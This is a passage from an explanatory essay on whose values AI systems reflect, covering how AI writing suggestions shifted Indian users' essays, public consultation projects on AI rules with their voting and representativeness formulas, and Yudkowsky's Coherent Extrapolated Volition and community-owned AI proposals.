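Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and lighting earthen lamps. With the suggestions, they wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and a time of happiness and warmth. Their descriptions of biryani left out regional recipes and side dishes, and instead mentioned "rich flavors and spices".

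People's choices of subject changed less than their style. GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas hardly changed, from 3 of 24 to 5 of 36. The number of Indian essays about sushi, another early suggestion, rose from zero to three. The groups were small. The similarity tests also treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent, although the same few dozen people wrote them, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The study measured style rather than values, and only while people were using the tool.

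It still reveals a gap in the four policies. A ten-word suggestion is too short to present a range of views, a limit that Sorensen and colleagues concede for short answers in general, and people who accept a phrase about Diwali don't feel they are taking advice. The default therefore matters most for suggestions like these. GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text contained enough Indian context, so a writing tool given more information about its user from the start could avoid some of the problem.

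### Asking the public

The people who will live with an AI system's defaults and limits could help choose them. Anthropic ran the Collective Constitutional AI experiment in the United States with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that also runs the Global Dialogues. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records what people around the world think of AI models. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared its own rules with public preferences.

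| Project | Who took part | What they did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Proposed and voted on rules for an AI | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result |
| PRISM | 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries | Rated answers in 8,011 conversations with 21 models | Researchers gained a public dataset |
| Collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States | Ranked four possible answers to sensitive questions | OpenAI changed parts of its Model Spec and rejected other proposals |
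| Global Dialogues | About 1,000 people in each of seven rounds, from 50 to 70 countries | Answered questions about AI and explained their views | Researchers use the answers to test models |

#### Turning votes into rules

Participants in the American experiment cast 38,252 votes on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". After removing duplicates and nonsense, Huang and colleagues had 275 statements. A program sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions. The score of a statement *s* was the product of the agreement in each group:

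score(*s*) = *P*(agree | group A) × *P*(agree | group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to become a rule. If 95% of group A and 50% of group B agree with a statement, it scores only 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. If two-thirds of voters are in group A, the statement fails even though about 80% of all voters support it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, because the larger group can't outvote the smaller one, but it protects only groups large enough for the program to find. If a religious community makes up 2% of the population, its unanimous opposition barely lowers the score.

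About half of the ideas in the public's rules also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their rules. The one with the public's rules showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested and did equally well at mathematics and language. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution for Claude 3, its next generation of models.

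Most of the votes were not close, so Americans seem to agree on much of what they want from a chatbot. They may have agreed because the statements were general. Almost anyone can support a chatbot being "as unbiased and objective as possible" and still disagree with others about what an unbiased answer to Meera would be. The method also didn't specify how the model should handle conflicts between rules.

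#### No model for everyone

PRISM shows more disagreement because participants rated real answers, often on subjects they considered controversial. Some models' rankings varied by region, with one Llama model falling seven places among participants in Asia and a Mistral model rising seven places in Africa. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice when it appeared with three other randomly chosen models. That is above the 25% expected by chance, but participants still preferred another model more than half the time.

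Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, the average American was at least as satisfied as when a representative sample of 100 chose, but Americans who weren't white were worse off. An average can hide a loss to a minority, which is a practical reason to report results by group.

The participants even disagreed about whether an AI should share their values. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the importance of this at 54 on average, with answers spread across the whole scale. Qualities such as factual accuracy averaged 86 to 89, with little variation.

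#### Who is missing?

The Collective Intelligence Project describes its Global Dialogues sample as representative of the globe. Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, checked this by comparing the share of participants in each category (*p*) with that category's share of the world's population (*q*):

index = 1 − ½ Σ |*p* − *q*|

A perfect match scores 1. The seven rounds averaged 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent, but only 0.60 for country and 0.34 for the combination of country, gender and age. A score of 0.34 means that about two-thirds of the sample's weight would have to move to other categories for a perfect match, for example from young men in one country to older women in another. A survey of 1,000 people can't score much above 0.79 on the combined measure, because there are more categories than people, but the Dialogues score less than half of that.

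PRISM and OpenAI's project both required participants to know English. OpenAI also chose the questions and reviewed the proposed changes without consulting the participants again. It reports that people agreed with its Model Spec about 80% of the time. But OpenAI used a model to make this comparison and had already trained that model on human preferences, which may explain some of the agreement.

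The larger limitation is that these projects are consultations, and the company decides what to do with what it hears. Agnew, research director at the Collective Intelligence Project, wants public views to feed directly into tests of AI systems, which would at least let outsiders check whether a company has listened. The same limitation applies when companies consult experts. Anthropic, for example, has consulted theologians and ethicists about Claude's behaviour, according to Scientific American's *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?*.

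### What should a superintelligent system want?

A user can ignore an AI assistant's advice or try a different assistant. People would have fewer ways to avoid a superintelligence that ran much of the economy. It couldn't stay neutral by listing different opinions, because each of its actions would favour some values over others. An early mistake about which values it should follow might be impossible to correct.

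In his 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that programmers have an AI system work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up closer together. The system would then act on the wishes that converge, instead of following a moral code taken from its programmers or anyone else.

The "extrapolated" part starts with correcting ordinary mistakes. Suppose Meera wants to accept her suitor because she believes he is happy for her to keep working, but he has told his mother that she will stop. If Meera knew this, she might refuse, and a wise friend would care about what she would want if she knew. The later steps take the machine further from her present wishes, because it has to predict what she would think after years of reflection, as a person she only hopes to become. Yudkowsky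 wanted it to keep track of how uncertain such predictions are, how much a person's wishes contradict one another, and how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

The "coherent" part combines everyone's extrapolated wishes. The machine acts where those wishes agree strongly and holds back where they conflict. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for people's wishes to stop an action than to start one. He argued that the proposal leaves room for moral growth, whereas a machine that enforced the values of ancient Athens would have preserved slavery. He also thought it gives people less reason to fight over who programs the machine, since everybody's wishes count.

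#### What if cultures don't converge?

More knowledge would settle some disagreements. If people argue about arranged marriage because they disagree about whether such couples end up happier, they might stop once they know the answer. But people may also weigh loyalty to parents against freedom of choice differently, and two well-informed people can keep doing so indefinitely. The result of the extrapolation might also depend on the order in which a person reflects on things. If Meera first reflects on her grandmother's life, she may end up with different values than if she first reflects on her own ambitions, and nobody has shown that both orders must lead to the same values.

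The history of values gives limited reason to expect them to converge. Countries tend to move in the same direction on the cultural map, but the gaps between them have stayed large. These changes also reflect wealth and schooling more than calm reflection, so we can't infer from them what people would want under Yudkowsky's conditions.

Programmers could also make cultures appear to converge. Someone has to define "grown up closer together", and a childhood shared in a village near Lucknow would probably produce different adults from one shared in Palo Alto. A machine trained mainly on text from rich countries might predict that everyone, after enough thought, would agree with the people of those countries. There is some reason for this worry in today's language models, which often give answers close to their usual ones even when a prompt asks them to answer as someone from elsewhere.

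The machine will do little if people's extrapolated wishes agree on little. That could still be valuable if almost everyone's wishes include avoiding extinction and forced labour. The result would resemble Rawls's overlapping consensus and cover about as little. A machine meant to do more would have to weigh conflicting wishes, which brings back the question of how to treat minorities. Yudkowsky later wrote that coherent extrapolated volition was too complicated a goal for the first advanced AI, and that this AI should have a much more limited task.

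Governments can agree on the simpler-sounding aim that people should stay in control of AI, which Xi Jinping stated in Shanghai. But they would still have to settle whose values AI should follow, because "people" could mean a company, a ruling party or everyone.

In *6-Pack of Care*, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green question the assumption that there should be one system for everyone. They want many small AI systems that communities own and can inspect, correct and switch off. Communities would then not have to agree on values, and a mistake in one system would not affect everyone. They accept that their proposal doesn't solve the problem of controlling the most powerful models. Local ownership by itself also wouldn't protect people from their own community. If the elders of Meera's neighbourhood owned the assistant, they could have it tell every young woman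 to obey her parents, so young women would still need a right to refuse that the elders couldn't vote away.
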